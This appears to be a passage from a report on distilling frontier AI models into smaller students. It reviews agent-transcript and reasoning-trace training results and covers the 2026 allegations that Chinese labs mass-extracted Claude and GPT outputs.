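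When the researchers forced the student to choose a different command each time it repeated itself, repetition fell sharply, but the score slipped to 38.4%. The repetition therefore seems to be mostly a symptom of the student reaching situations it can't handle. This fits exposure bias, since the student had trained only on attempts in which Claude eventually succeeded.

Later coding students scored much higher. In February 2026, *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* reported that a student built on Qwen3-30B-A3B had improved from 22.0% to 64.0% on SWE-bench Verified. This closed 76% of the gap to Claude Sonnet 4.5, which scored 77.2% and was not necessarily the student's teacher. The paper also gives a reason to doubt the value of artificial bugs. In a controlled comparison, a student trained on SWE-smith's data did slightly worse than one trained on SWE-Gym, a much smaller set of real issues.

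### Toucan's 1.5 million records

In *TOUCAN*, Xu, Meza Soria and colleagues (2025) relied on real tools and a model's judgment rather than test suites, which most requests to online services lack. The tools used the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an Anthropic standard that lets any model connect to a service in the same way. The researchers started with about 2,800 MCP servers and kept the 495 that worked remotely, needed no password or key, and passed a trial.

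The teachers were three open-weight models: OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3-32B. Using open teachers avoids the 2026 dispute over training on Claude and GPT outputs. The teachers produced 1.53 million transcripts, which GPT-OSS-120B graded for completeness and conciseness. The students trained on 119,300 of the best, about 8% of the total.

The students were versions of Qwen2.5. One test was the third version of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), which checks whether a model makes the right calls. The others, τ-bench and τ²-bench, simulate customer service, with GPT-4o playing the customer:

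| Student | BFCL V3, before and after | τ-bench, before and after | τ²-bench, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 55.1 → 58.3 | 15.0 → 22.5 | 16.1 → 17.8 |
| 14B | 57.7 → 65.1 | 30.9 → 35.2 | 24.5 → 30.4 |
| 32B | 61.7 → 70.5 | 38.8 → 42.3 | 29.4 → 31.6 |

Qwen3-32B, one of the teachers, scored 69.3 on BFCL. The smallest student closed 22% of the gap to it, the middle one closed 64%, and the largest slightly outscored it, matching OpenAI's GPT-4.5 Preview at 70.3. The two larger students gained less on customer-service tasks than on BFCL, while the smallest gained most on τ-bench. None of the three improved on τ²-bench's telecoms tasks, and the 7-billion-parameter student's score there fell from 16.7 to 10.5.

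The results depended on the type of transcript. When Xu and colleagues trained the 14-billion-parameter model only on transcripts that answered a single request, its score rose on BFCL, which tests tool calling, but fell from 44.5 to 37.0 on τ-bench's shop tasks, which also test how well a model deals with a customer. After they added requests that the available tools could not meet, more varied tasks and longer conversations, the τ-bench score reached 48.5.

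### WEFT and longer tasks

In *WEFT* (September 2026), Mao, He and colleagues returned to automatic checks. They had AI agents build 8,172 artificial MCP servers with their own databases, so a program could check whether a model had, for example, actually changed a booking. They then linked small tasks into 11,884 long ones, with a median of 20 parts each.

The teacher was Kimi K3, a newer open-weight model from Moonshot AI. A teacher that completes each part of a 20-part task with 95% probability completes all 20 only 36% of the time, so requiring a perfect run would discard a lot of good work. Instead, the researchers checked each part as Kimi K3 finished it. After a failure, they restored the database and conversation to the start of that part and let the teacher retry it up to three times. With the same number of transcripts, this method raised a student's scores by about two points on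 two tests of long tasks and made almost no difference on a third.

They also recorded the same tasks in three harnesses, the software that gives a model its instructions and carries out its tool calls. Going from one harness to three raised the largest student's score from 13.7 to 26.5 on AutomationBench, a test of office workflows, and from 32.4 to 46.0 on Toolathlon-Verified, another test of long tasks. Some of the gain may come from having more transcripts, but the result fits AgentRefine's finding that students can become dependent on one way of presenting a task.

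The two smaller students then went through reinforcement learning on a separate set of 1,954 tasks. The table gives Alibaba's own versions of the same models for comparison:

| Model | BFCL V4 | τ²-bench | Claw-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 40.4 | 26.2 | 25.6 |
| 8B student after transcripts | 52.0 | 59.7 | 31.2 |
| 8B student after reinforcement learning | 52.3 | 62.3 | 35.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 41.0 | 32.4 | 24.7 |
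| 14B student after transcripts | 59.7 | 64.0 | 35.2 |
| 14B student after reinforcement learning | 62.2 | 67.6 | 43.8 |

Transcripts account for 88% to 98% of the total gain on the first two tests, but only 55% on Claw-Eval, a test of autonomous agents. Mao and colleagues say they started from the "base models". If these were the pretrained-only versions, training on the transcripts also had to replace Alibaba's chat training, and these percentages understate the transcripts' contribution.

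The largest student, however, scored lower than Alibaba's own Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on all three tests, with 63.4, 74.3 and 64.0 against 67.3, 81.2 and 65.4. An outside group's transcripts are less useful when the model's developer has already trained it well for the same work.

### Why reinforcement learning comes after transcripts

Reinforcement learning can reduce exposure bias because the student trains on its own attempts. The student may also find methods the teacher never used. Reinforcement learning does not require access to the teacher, which is useful when the teacher is a closed model.

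Several of these projects use a method called GRPO. The student attempts the same task several times, and each attempt i receives a reward rᵢ. The method compares that reward with the others in the group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) ÷ s

Here r̄ is the group's average reward and s is its standard deviation. Training makes the choices in an attempt more likely if A is positive and less likely if it is negative. Suppose two of eight attempts succeed, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so A is 1.73 for each success and −0.58 for each failure. If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the average and the student learns nothing from the rewards.

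A weak student needs transcripts before reinforcement learning because it otherwise succeeds too rarely to learn from its own attempts. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents*, trained Qwen2.5 models to plan trips that satisfy a budget and other requirements. The 7-billion-parameter model initially succeeded 0.1% of the time. Training on 1,198 successful transcripts from the open model DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp raised its success rate to 19.7%. If every task were equally hard, this would raise the chance of at least one success in a group of eight attempts from less than 1% to 83%. Reinforcement learning then raised the model's success rate to 62.8%. Giving partial credit for plans that met some of the requirements also made learning easier.

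Long tasks create another difficulty, because one reward for a whole attempt gives its good and bad steps the same credit. In WEFT, scoring whole attempts lowered both students' results on τ²-bench. Results improved when the student instead tried each part several times from the same starting point, with each try rewarded separately.

### How much each stage contributes

A fuller comparison would also include reinforcement learning without any transcripts. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ENVFACTORY*, ran all the combinations on small Qwen3 models. These are their scores on the part of BFCL V3 that involves several rounds of conversation:

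| Student | Before | Transcripts only | Reinforcement learning only | Transcripts, then reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 16.8 | 23.3 | 18.3 | 28.4 |
| 4B | 33.5 | 44.3 | 41.4 | 48.5 |
| 8B | 41.3 | 46.5 | 44.4 | 49.0 |

Training on transcripts alone beat reinforcement learning alone at every model size, and the smallest model gained very little from reinforcement learning until it had been trained on transcripts. Combining the two worked best, although it also used more training tasks. On VitaBench, however, which simulates services such as food delivery, the 4-billion-parameter model gained more from reinforcement learning alone than from transcripts alone.

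In the travel-planning study, by contrast, reinforcement learning accounted for more than two thirds of the 7-billion-parameter model's improvement. Wu and colleagues had deliberately kept the transcript stage small, and then used reinforcement learning on a single kind of task. WEFT had about ten times as many transcripts, covering thousands of tools. How much reinforcement learning can add seems to depend heavily on how much the transcripts have already covered.

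The stages also differed in their effects on unfamiliar tasks, with nearly all the improvement coming from the transcripts and too much practice on one task sometimes undoing part of it. Wu and colleagues tested their travel planners on seven sets of factual questions, with a Wikipedia search tool. Training on the transcripts raised the 7-billion-parameter model's average score from 18.1 to 41.9. The version of reinforcement learning that worked best for travel planning then lowered it to 36.7. With a reward that gave less partial credit, the average was 42.9, but the travel-planning score was about four points lower.

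Some of what a student learns from transcripts may be advice it could have followed without training. In *D-SKILL*, Yuan, Li and Gonzalez (2026) had a model compare a teacher's transcripts with a student's and write instructions for the student to read before each task. With GPT-5.6 Terra as the teacher, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's score on spreadsheet tasks rose from 28.0 to 73.1, closing 89% of the gap with the teacher without any change to the student's weights. However, the researchers had given the teacher a written guide to widen the gap, and that kind of advantage is easy to pass on through written instructions. On chess puzzles, where they do not mention such a guide, the method still closed 75% to 88% of the gap.

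### Scores in November 2026

Dong, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *ToolSpace*, give the most recent scores for students and teachers on the same tests. They trained Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on 34,376 transcripts from Kimi K3 and then used reinforcement learning on 653 tasks. The last column compares the finished student with its teacher:

| Test | Base | After transcripts | After reinforcement learning | Kimi K3 | Claude Opus 5 | Share of the gap to Kimi K3 closed |
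|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutomationBench (office workflows) | 8.2 | 45.8 | 45.8 | 44.8 | 45.6 | 103% |
| τ³-bench (banking) | 9.3 | 34.0 | 42.3 | 37.1 | 48.7 | 119% |
| BFCL V4 (tool calls) | 60.0 | 74.3 | 74.8 | 69.1 | 80.6 | 163% |
| JobBench (professional tasks) | 6.4 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 54.3 | 68.0 | 70% |
| SkillsBench (combining skills) | 30.7 | 42.4 | 45.3 | 51.9 | 63.7 | 69% |
| OfficeQA Pro (questions on documents) | 45.9 | 48.9 | 51.9 | 65.4 | 67.2 | 31% |
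| Harvey LAB (legal work) | 0.8 | 1.7 | 2.5 | 25.4 | 22.7 | 7% |
| Average | 23.0 | 41.0 | 43.2 | 49.7 | 56.6 | 76% |

Training on transcripts closed an average of 67% of the gap, and reinforcement learning raised that to 76%. The student outscored its teacher on three tests but hardly improved at legal work. It learned from the transcripts to combine many tools, which is most of the difficulty in office workflows. Legal work probably depends more on knowledge and judgment that a small model lacks.

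Dong and colleagues also trained a much larger open model, the 744-billion-parameter GLM-5.2, on transcripts alone. Its average rose from 44.6 to 56.6, level with Claude Opus 5 and well above Kimi K3. Dong and colleagues argue that a student could not pass its teacher just by copying its abilities. But GLM-5.2 started only five points behind its teacher, and the researchers had removed every transcript that failed the checks. A student that learns only from its teacher's successes can become more reliable than the teacher. Claude Opus 5 was also no longer Anthropic's best model; Claude Opus 5.5 scored 59.2 on AutomationBench, against 54.7 for the trained GLM-5.2.

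### Unfamiliar tools, errors and long tasks

Dong and colleagues tested the value of variety by reducing the training data in two ways. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which started at 8.2 on AutomationBench, scored 25.2 after training on a sixteenth of the transcripts, but only 9.2 after training on transcripts from a sixteenth of the environments. A couple of thousand transcripts were enough for a large gain, but only if they covered many kinds of tools.

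The telecoms tasks in τ²-bench, where the agent often has to guide customers through steps on their own phones, show how uneven the coverage can be. All three ENVFACTORY students and Toucan's smallest student scored lower on these tasks after training. WEFT's 14-billion-parameter student scored 76.3, compared with 14.9 for Qwen3-14B. WEFT's transcripts included conversations in which a simulated user revealed requests one at a time, which may have helped.

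There is less evidence about recovery from errors. Toucan's filter removed transcripts in which a tool returned a failure, so its students had few chances to learn how to respond. The study of static tool-use training found that models trained only on successful calls handle broken tools poorly. ToolSpace deliberately kept cases in which a different tool worked after a call failed. Wu and colleagues made tools fail at random during reinforcement learning. A failure rate of up to 5% did little harm to their 3-billion-parameter student, but 10% clearly lowered its success. They tested the student with working tools, so their results show how failures disrupt learning, not how well the student recovers from them.

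Long tasks remain hard even for the strongest models in these comparisons. Dong and colleagues built a harder version of AutomationBench in which models made an average of 56 to 61 tool calls per task, compared with 27 to 44 in the original. Claude Opus 5.5's score fell from 59.2 to 26.3, and GPT-6.1 Sol's from 50.8 to 24.7. At those success rates, a developer who keeps only successful transcripts would have to discard about three quarters of a frontier teacher's attempts, and would have few examples of the hardest tasks for training a student.

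## Reasoning traces as training data

The transcripts used to train agents include a line or two of thought before each action. Mathematics transcripts usually contain no actions, so nearly all of their text is written reasoning. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that reasons at length before it answers, along with six smaller models trained on its reasoning traces. The best of these scored within eight points of R1 on a hard mathematics competition.

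### One problem with and without the working

Consider a problem adapted from GSM8K, the set of school arithmetic questions. A plane has 12 rows of 8 seats, and the airline may fill only three quarters of them. How many seats stay empty? A student could train on any of these replies:

| Form | What the student learns to write |
|---|---|
| Answer only | 24 |
| Short trace | 12 × 8 = 96 seats. Three quarters of 96 is 72. 96 − 72 = 24. |
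| Long trace | The same steps, then: Wait, let me check. A quarter of the seats stay empty, and a quarter of 96 is 24. That matches. |

A language model does a fixed amount of computation for each token. With the answer-only form, it has to multiply, take a fraction and subtract before it writes anything. Suppose the student gives "24" a probability of 0.02, for a loss of 3.9. Training can lower that loss by linking this question to the number 24, but that link won't help with the next question.

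With the short trace, the student can read each result before it works out the next. It might give "96" a probability of 0.9, "72" a probability of 0.8 and the final "24" a probability of 0.9. The product is 0.65, so the loss on the three numbers is only 0.43. This student could do every step before training and mainly needed to learn to write them down. The long trace also shows the student how to check its work, which gives it a way to recover from mistakes.

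Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *The Distillation Game*, measured the difference on Llama-3.2-3B, a small model from Meta. They trained it on questions with answers alone, or on traces from one of three commercial models. They tested it on GSM8K and on MATH, a set of competition problems:

| Training data | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.76% | 1.01% |
| Questions and answers | 3.43% | 11.25% |
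| Traces from Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 51.75% | 12.09% |
| Traces from Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.57% | 16.33% |
| Traces from GPT-5.4 mini | 54.78% | 14.83% |

On GSM8K, students trained on traces scored about 50 points higher than those trained on answers alone. No teacher can score above 100%, so each student trained on traces closed at least 51% of the gap to its teacher. The starting score of 0.76% is too low to be a fair measure of the model's arithmetic, probably because the pretrained model rarely gave answers in the expected form. But the students trained on answers alone had seen that form and still scored only 3.43%.

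On MATH, training on the traces raised scores by only 1 to 5 points over training on answers alone. The problems are harder, and a 3-billion-parameter model may not know the methods they need. The length limit may also have mattered, because the researchers cut training texts off at 2,048 tokens, which is plenty for school arithmetic but short for a competition problem.

Companies often show users a summary in place of a model's full reasoning, partly to make distillation harder. Allouah and colleagues found that training on summaries still clearly improved the student, though less than training on full traces. Answers alone were generally the least useful. These results make sense if the student mostly needs the intermediate results. A summary that included the plane's 96 seats and the 72 the airline may fill would contain everything important in the short trace.

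### How DeepSeek made R1's students

DeepSeek's first reasoning model, R1-Zero, learned without example traces. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes applying GRPO, the method that compares several attempts at the same task, to the company's 671-billion-parameter base model. The model earned rewards for correct final answers and for putting its reasoning in the right place. Its score on the AIME 2024 competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its traces grew longer and began to include checks and changes of approach. The traces were also hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese.

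To make R1, the researchers first fine-tuned the base model on a few thousand traces that were easier to read, then used reinforcement learning again. They had the resulting model attempt a large set of problems several times each and kept only traces that reached the right answer. They also removed traces with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code. This gave them about 600,000 reasoning examples, and they added about 200,000 examples of other tasks, such as writing and translation.

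The full set had 804,745 examples, three quarters of them mathematics or code. The examples averaged 5,355 tokens, for a total of about 4.3 billion, nearly 30 times as much text as the largest set in the 2023 Berkeley experiment. DeepSeek estimated that creating the data took 5,000 hours of processor time and cost about $10,000.

The researchers then fine-tuned six open models from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families on this set, for two or three passes. They did not follow this with reinforcement learning, so the students missed the last stage of R1's own training, which included rewards for harmless answers. GPQA Diamond, in the table, consists of graduate-level science questions, and LiveCodeBench of programming contest problems:

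| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen student, 1.5B | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| Qwen student, 7B | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Llama student, 8B | 50.4 | 89.1 | 49.0 | 39.6 |
| Qwen student, 14B | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Qwen student, 32B | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Llama student, 70B | 70.0 | 94.5 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
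| GPT-4o | 9.3 | 74.6 | 49.9 | 32.9 |

DeepSeek did not report the students' scores before training, so the exact share of the gap each one closed is unknown. Assuming a starting score of 0 on AIME, the smallest student closed at most 36% of the gap, the 7-billion-parameter one 70%, and the 32-billion-parameter one, the largest Qwen model, 91%. If that largest Qwen model had started at 20, it would still have closed 88%.

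The smallest student scored three times as high as GPT-4o on AIME but about half as high on LiveCodeBench, and it was well behind on science. It started from a version of Qwen that Alibaba had specialised for mathematics, so it was already strong in that subject before it was trained on the traces.

Comparing the students with the final R1 also slightly understates how much they learned from their data. The version of R1 that generated the reasoning traces scored 74.0 on AIME, and the 32-billion-parameter student almost matched it. DeepSeek's own 671-billion-parameter base model surpassed it, reaching 78.1 after training on the same set. Keeping only correct answers probably made that higher score possible, as with the tool-using students that outscored Kimi K3.

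AIME 2024 was already public when developers trained these base models, and DeepSeek's researchers acknowledge that their filter could not catch reworded test questions. On AIME 2025, R1 solved 75% of the problems, about five points fewer than on AIME 2024. *OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025) reports that the 7-billion-parameter student fell from 51.3 to 38.0 between the same two competitions. Some of that fall could come from harder questions or from chance, since each competition has only 30 problems. But the student fell further than its teacher, so the 2024 scores may overstate how well it handles new problems.

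### Distillation against reinforcement learning

Could a smaller model have learned to reason without R1's traces, as R1-Zero had? DeepSeek tested this on Qwen2.5-32B, the base model of its 32-billion-parameter student. The researchers ran more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and science problems:

| Qwen2.5-32B after | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
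|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| Training on R1's traces | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |

The distilled model scored higher on every test, and by more than 25 points on AIME. As with the travel planners, a small model may succeed too rarely to learn much from rewards alone. In earlier trials with models of 7 and 16 billion parameters, DeepSeek found that answers just became repetitive as they grew longer. It had more success with another 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen2-Math, which scored 22.3% on AIME 2024 after reinforcement learning, compared with 7.9% for the model's ordinary chat version.

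The comparison leaves out the compute used to train the teacher. Training R1-Zero and R1 took about 142,000 hours of processor time, not counting the base model's pretraining, whereas creating the fine-tuning data took 5,000. Distillation therefore takes very little compute for anyone who already has a good teacher, but DeepSeek concluded that further advances might need stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

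It also tested only one recipe for reinforcement learning, and developers can combine the two methods. Other groups later applied reinforcement learning to R1's 7-billion-parameter student. In tests by Guha and colleagues, the student averaged 42.9 over 12 benchmarks, while two of the models built from it, AceReason and Skywork-OR1, averaged 52.9 and 51.6.

### From 1,000 traces to 1.2 million

R1's student models were trained on 800,000 examples, but a large model can learn a lot from far fewer. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) selected 1,000 questions for difficulty, diversity and quality, each with a reasoning trace from Google's Gemini. After training on these examples, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct solved 50% of the AIME 2024 problems.

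The researchers then raised this to 57% without further training, using a method they call budget forcing. When the model is about to stop reasoning, the software adds the word "Wait" to its text, and the model continues, often finding and correcting a mistake. The software can also end the reasoning at a set length and make the model answer.

*Continually self-improving AI* (2026) takes the result to mean that a pretrained model already has a latent ability to reason. Zeng and colleagues gave the same explanation for AgentTuning, and it's hard to see how 1,000 examples could have taught competition mathematics from nothing. But R1's student of the same size scored 72.6 with 800 times as many examples. The teachers and starting versions differed, so the amount of data doesn't explain the whole difference. Even so, 1,000 traces probably did not bring out everything the model could learn to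 do.

Smaller models seem to need many more. Guha and colleagues worked with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and tested successive datasets:

| Model | Training examples | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | None | 15.0 | 24.6 |
| Bespoke-Stratos-7B | 17,000 | 14.3 | 31.8 |
| OpenThinker-7B | 114,000 | 29.3 | 44.1 |
| OpenThinker2-7B | 1 million | 60.7 | 47.0 |
| OpenThinker3-7B | 1.2 million | 69.0 | 53.7 |

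Training on the first 17,000 examples did not improve the model's AIME score. The later datasets were both larger and better, so the table does not isolate the effect of size. The researchers studied the other choices in more than 1,000 controlled experiments. In most of these, they trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on 31,600 examples and changed one thing at a time.

The choice of questions mattered a great deal. With traces from the same teacher, the best source of programming questions gave an average score of 38.8 across eight tests, and the worst gave 21.6. Mixing in more sources lowered the average, from 41.3 with the best two to 36.4 with the best sixteen. This seems to be the opposite of the ToolSpace result, where variety was essential. The reason may be that an agent has to handle tools it has never seen, while most of these tests resemble one another and the extra sources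 were of lower quality.

Asking the teacher the same question 16 times worked about as well as finding new questions, which makes it easy to build a large dataset. Surprisingly, checking the answers did not help. For mathematics, the student averaged 40.0 when another model had verified the answers and 41.6 when the researchers picked answers at random. But in AgentTuning, removing failed attempts clearly improved the students. A long trace with a wrong final answer may still contain thousands of tokens of sound reasoning.

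Selection does help when some of the traces are nearly worthless. Allouah and colleagues gave each trace a training weight proportional to

exp(η · v)

where v estimates how much training on the trace would improve the student on a separate set of problems, and η sets how strongly the weights favour the best traces. With ordinary traces, the weights made no real difference to the GSM8K score, which was about 57% either way. The researchers then used traces from a teacher whose output they had deliberately altered to make it less useful for training. Some of these consisted largely of one word repeated over and over. Equal weights gave the student 34%, and the new weights gave it 52%.

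OpenThinker3 beat R1's 7-billion-parameter student by 15 points on AIME 2025, 53.3 to 38.0. Guha and colleagues also report a lead of more than 20 points on GPQA Diamond, but they measured R1's student at 33.2, whereas DeepSeek had reported 49.1. Against DeepSeek's figure, the lead would be less than five points.

### When a weaker teacher works better

OpenThinker3's teacher was QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, even though R1 was the stronger model on average. R1 beat it by 8 points on GPQA Diamond and by 23 on JEEBench, a set of questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The researchers chose QwQ because its students did better in a direct comparison:

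| Teacher | Student's average after code traces | Student's average after mathematics traces |
|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 44.2 | 44.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 42.3 | 41.6 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 29.0 | 30.6 |

The advantage over R1 was only two or three points, and R1's code traces produced a slightly better student in science. But R1's greater ability clearly did not carry over to its students. The experiments with Llama-3.2-3B gave a similar result. Llama scored about 57% on GSM8K and 15% on MATH when trained on traces from R1's 7-billion-parameter student, roughly the same as with traces from Claude or GPT.

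One likely reason is that QwQ's writing was more familiar to the student. Ren and colleagues found that models learned more easily from text to which they already assigned high probability. QwQ and the OpenThoughts student both come from the Qwen family, so QwQ's text may have been easier for the student to predict. A teacher's skill also matters less if the student can't follow its steps, and on problems that several teachers can solve, the strongest adds little.

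Student size affects the choice too. Li, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, trained ten models on solutions to 7,500 MATH problems. They compared long traces from an early version of QwQ with short ones from an ordinary chat model of the same size. In a separate comparison, the teacher was a chat model with either 72 billion or 3 billion parameters. The scores are averages over five mathematics tests:

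| Qwen2.5 student | Long traces | Short traces | 72B teacher | 3B teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 14.8 | 19.5 | 16.9 | 20.4 |
| 1.5B | 27.0 | 34.2 | 32.2 | 33.0 |
| 3B | 40.3 | 43.4 | 39.7 | 39.4 |
| 7B | 48.9 | 47.2 | 48.9 | 42.3 |
| 14B | 59.2 | 54.3 | 52.9 | 49.9 |
| 32B | 73.0 | 59.3 | 59.5 | 53.0 |

Students of up to 3 billion parameters did worse with long traces than with short ones, while all larger students did better. Llama models showed the same change between 3 and 8 billion parameters. The pattern for teacher size was weaker, since only the very smallest students did better with the small teacher and some differences were under one point. Two of the five tests have only a few dozen questions, so a single answer can noticeably change a score.

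Exposure bias may explain part of the trouble with long traces. A student that makes an unrecoverable mistake once every 5,000 tokens on average would get through a 500-token solution 90% of the time, but a 6,000-token one only 30% of the time. A capable student can make up for this because long traces also teach it to look for errors. A weak one may learn to write "Wait" without being able to tell what went wrong. Li and colleagues found that training mostly changed the probabilities of words such as "wait" and "but", which belong more to the style of reasoning than to its content.

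Li and colleagues also found that knowledge of the subject helps. A 1.5-billion-parameter model specialised for mathematics lost much less from long traces than a general model of the same size. This fits the result for DeepSeek's smallest student, which reached 83.9 on MATH-500 after training on traces averaging thousands of tokens. That student started from a mathematical base model and had about 100 times as many examples as Li and colleagues' students. Small models can evidently learn from long traces, but a few thousand are not enough for a small general-purpose model.

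Mixing the two kinds of trace worked better than using either alone. With one long trace for every four short ones, the 3-billion-parameter student averaged 45.9, compared with 43.4 for short traces alone and 40.3 for long traces alone. Later research has mostly supported these results. *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?* (2026) cites studies in which even a few long traces sharply reduced small students' scores, and others in which the strongest teacher was not always the best. It also describes teachers set partway between long reasoning and ordinary answers, and their students typically did best at an intermediate setting.

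### Why traces succeeded where chat data had failed

In 2023, Gudibande and colleagues found that training LLaMA on ChatGPT conversations did not improve its school arithmetic at all. Two years later, models trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs were solving competition problems. The data, the tasks and the base models had all changed.

The form of the data matters even when the base model stays the same. Llama-3.2-3B solved 3% of GSM8K problems after training on answers and more than 50% after training on traces. The Berkeley conversations included some explanations, but most had nothing to do with calculation. R1's data consisted mainly of worked solutions. It had about 30 times as many tokens, and every reasoning example had passed a check.

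Using mathematics and code made that check possible. These tasks also depend less on remembering facts, where the Berkeley student models did worst. The new student models have not obviously improved at that. On multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test that covers many specialist subjects, OpenThinker3 scored 10.2, below its base model's 12.7. By this measure, the Berkeley group's doubts about transferring a teacher's broad knowledge still stand.

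The base models had improved as well. In Li and colleagues' study, the version of Llama-3.2-3B that Meta had already trained to follow instructions scored 77.5% on GSM8K after training on short solutions to other problems, compared with 52% to 55% for the version without Meta's instruction training after training on traces from commercial models. The pretraining data of recent base models may also include reasoning written by other models. DeepSeek says it did not deliberately include such text in its own base model's training data, but that some web pages it collected contained many answers written by OpenAI's models.

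These experiments don't show how much each change contributed. To find out, researchers could train the original LLaMA on R1's traces and a current base model on the Berkeley conversations. If R1's traces failed to improve LLaMA, the base model would be the main reason for the student models' success. If the traces did improve it, the Berkeley group's main problem would have been its data.

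## The 2026 dispute over training on Claude and GPT outputs

When DeepSeek released R1, OpenAI accused it of training on reasoning traces from OpenAI's models. DeepSeek says the OpenAI text in its base model's training data came from web pages. During 2026 the dispute grew to include most of the large Chinese developers and the US and Chinese governments. The parties disagree about whether these companies took text from Claude and GPT improperly, and about how much of the companies' progress is due to that text.

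### The allegations

In February 2026, OpenAI alleged in a memo to the House Select Committee on China that DeepSeek employees had written code to "obtain outputs for distillation in programmatic ways", according to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026).

Anthropic followed on 23 February with numbers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributed more than 16 million exchanges with Claude to three Chinese companies, through about 24,000 accounts that it called fraudulent. In June it accused a fourth. eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* (2026) describes a letter of 10 June to two US senators, which blamed people linked to Alibaba's Qwen lab for more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. The alleged targets were mostly the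 skills that agents need:

| Company | Disclosed | Exchanges | Capabilities said to be targeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | February | over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, rewording politically sensitive answers |
| Moonshot AI | February | over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, data analysis, operating a computer, vision |
| MiniMax | February | over 13 million | Coding agents, tool use |
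| Alibaba | June | over 28.8 million | Agentic reasoning, software engineering, long tasks |

Some of this goes beyond simple distillation, or copying answers. Anthropic said that DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against rubrics so that the grades could serve as rewards in reinforcement learning. MiniMax's campaign was still running when Anthropic found it. Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, and says that MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

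In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) attributed further campaigns to seven Chinese labs. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) gives Anthropic's figures for five of them: over 151 million exchanges for Alibaba and 23 million for Moonshot from May to July, 12.1 million for DeepSeek in 14 days of July, 3.4 million for Zhipu in 17 days, and 400,000 for Xiaomi in 20 days. Alibaba's two totals cover some of the same weeks, so they can't be added together.

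On 8 September, the US National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA alleged in a joint advisory that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) had extracted billions of tokens from American models since 2024 (Defense One, *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn*, 2026). On 30 September, OpenAI also accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation (Ruberry, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*, 2026).

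Anthropic said it had identified the companies behind the February campaigns "with high confidence", using network addresses, data attached to the requests and, in some cases, confirmation from other firms. But the counts come from Anthropic, and *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* (2026), by SCSP, an American think tank that favours stronger action, describes them as allegations, not independently verified counts. An exchange with Claude also does not prove that its text was used to train a model.

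### The replies

The accused companies have said little. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not answered the February allegations when TechInformed covered them, and Alibaba had not answered a June request for comment from *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, instead quoted Tian Feng, former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime. He called the accusation an attempt to "kick away the ladder" and said that distillation is common across the industry.

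In April, the Chinese embassy in Washington called American claims "pure slander", PC Gamer reported. The Ministry of Commerce called the September advisory groundless and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies. According to Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, the ministry mainly argued that distillation is a neutral method that American companies also use. That would be a defence even if every alleged exchange had taken place, but it doesn't answer the complaint that the companies obtained the text by deception.

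### What Chinese researchers have published

Better evidence that Chinese developers train on American outputs comes from their own papers. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. The resulting article, AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), describes three projects:

- In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and translated them with GPT-4o mini. This gave them 10,750 examples in two languages, which they used to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further.
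- In April 2025, Alibaba's own researchers used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese. They refined and scored the answers, then trained smaller Qwen models on them.
- In February 2026, researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong and the food-delivery company Meituan had GPT-4o write plans for groups of AI agents working on programming problems. They used the plans to train a smaller model to organise such work.

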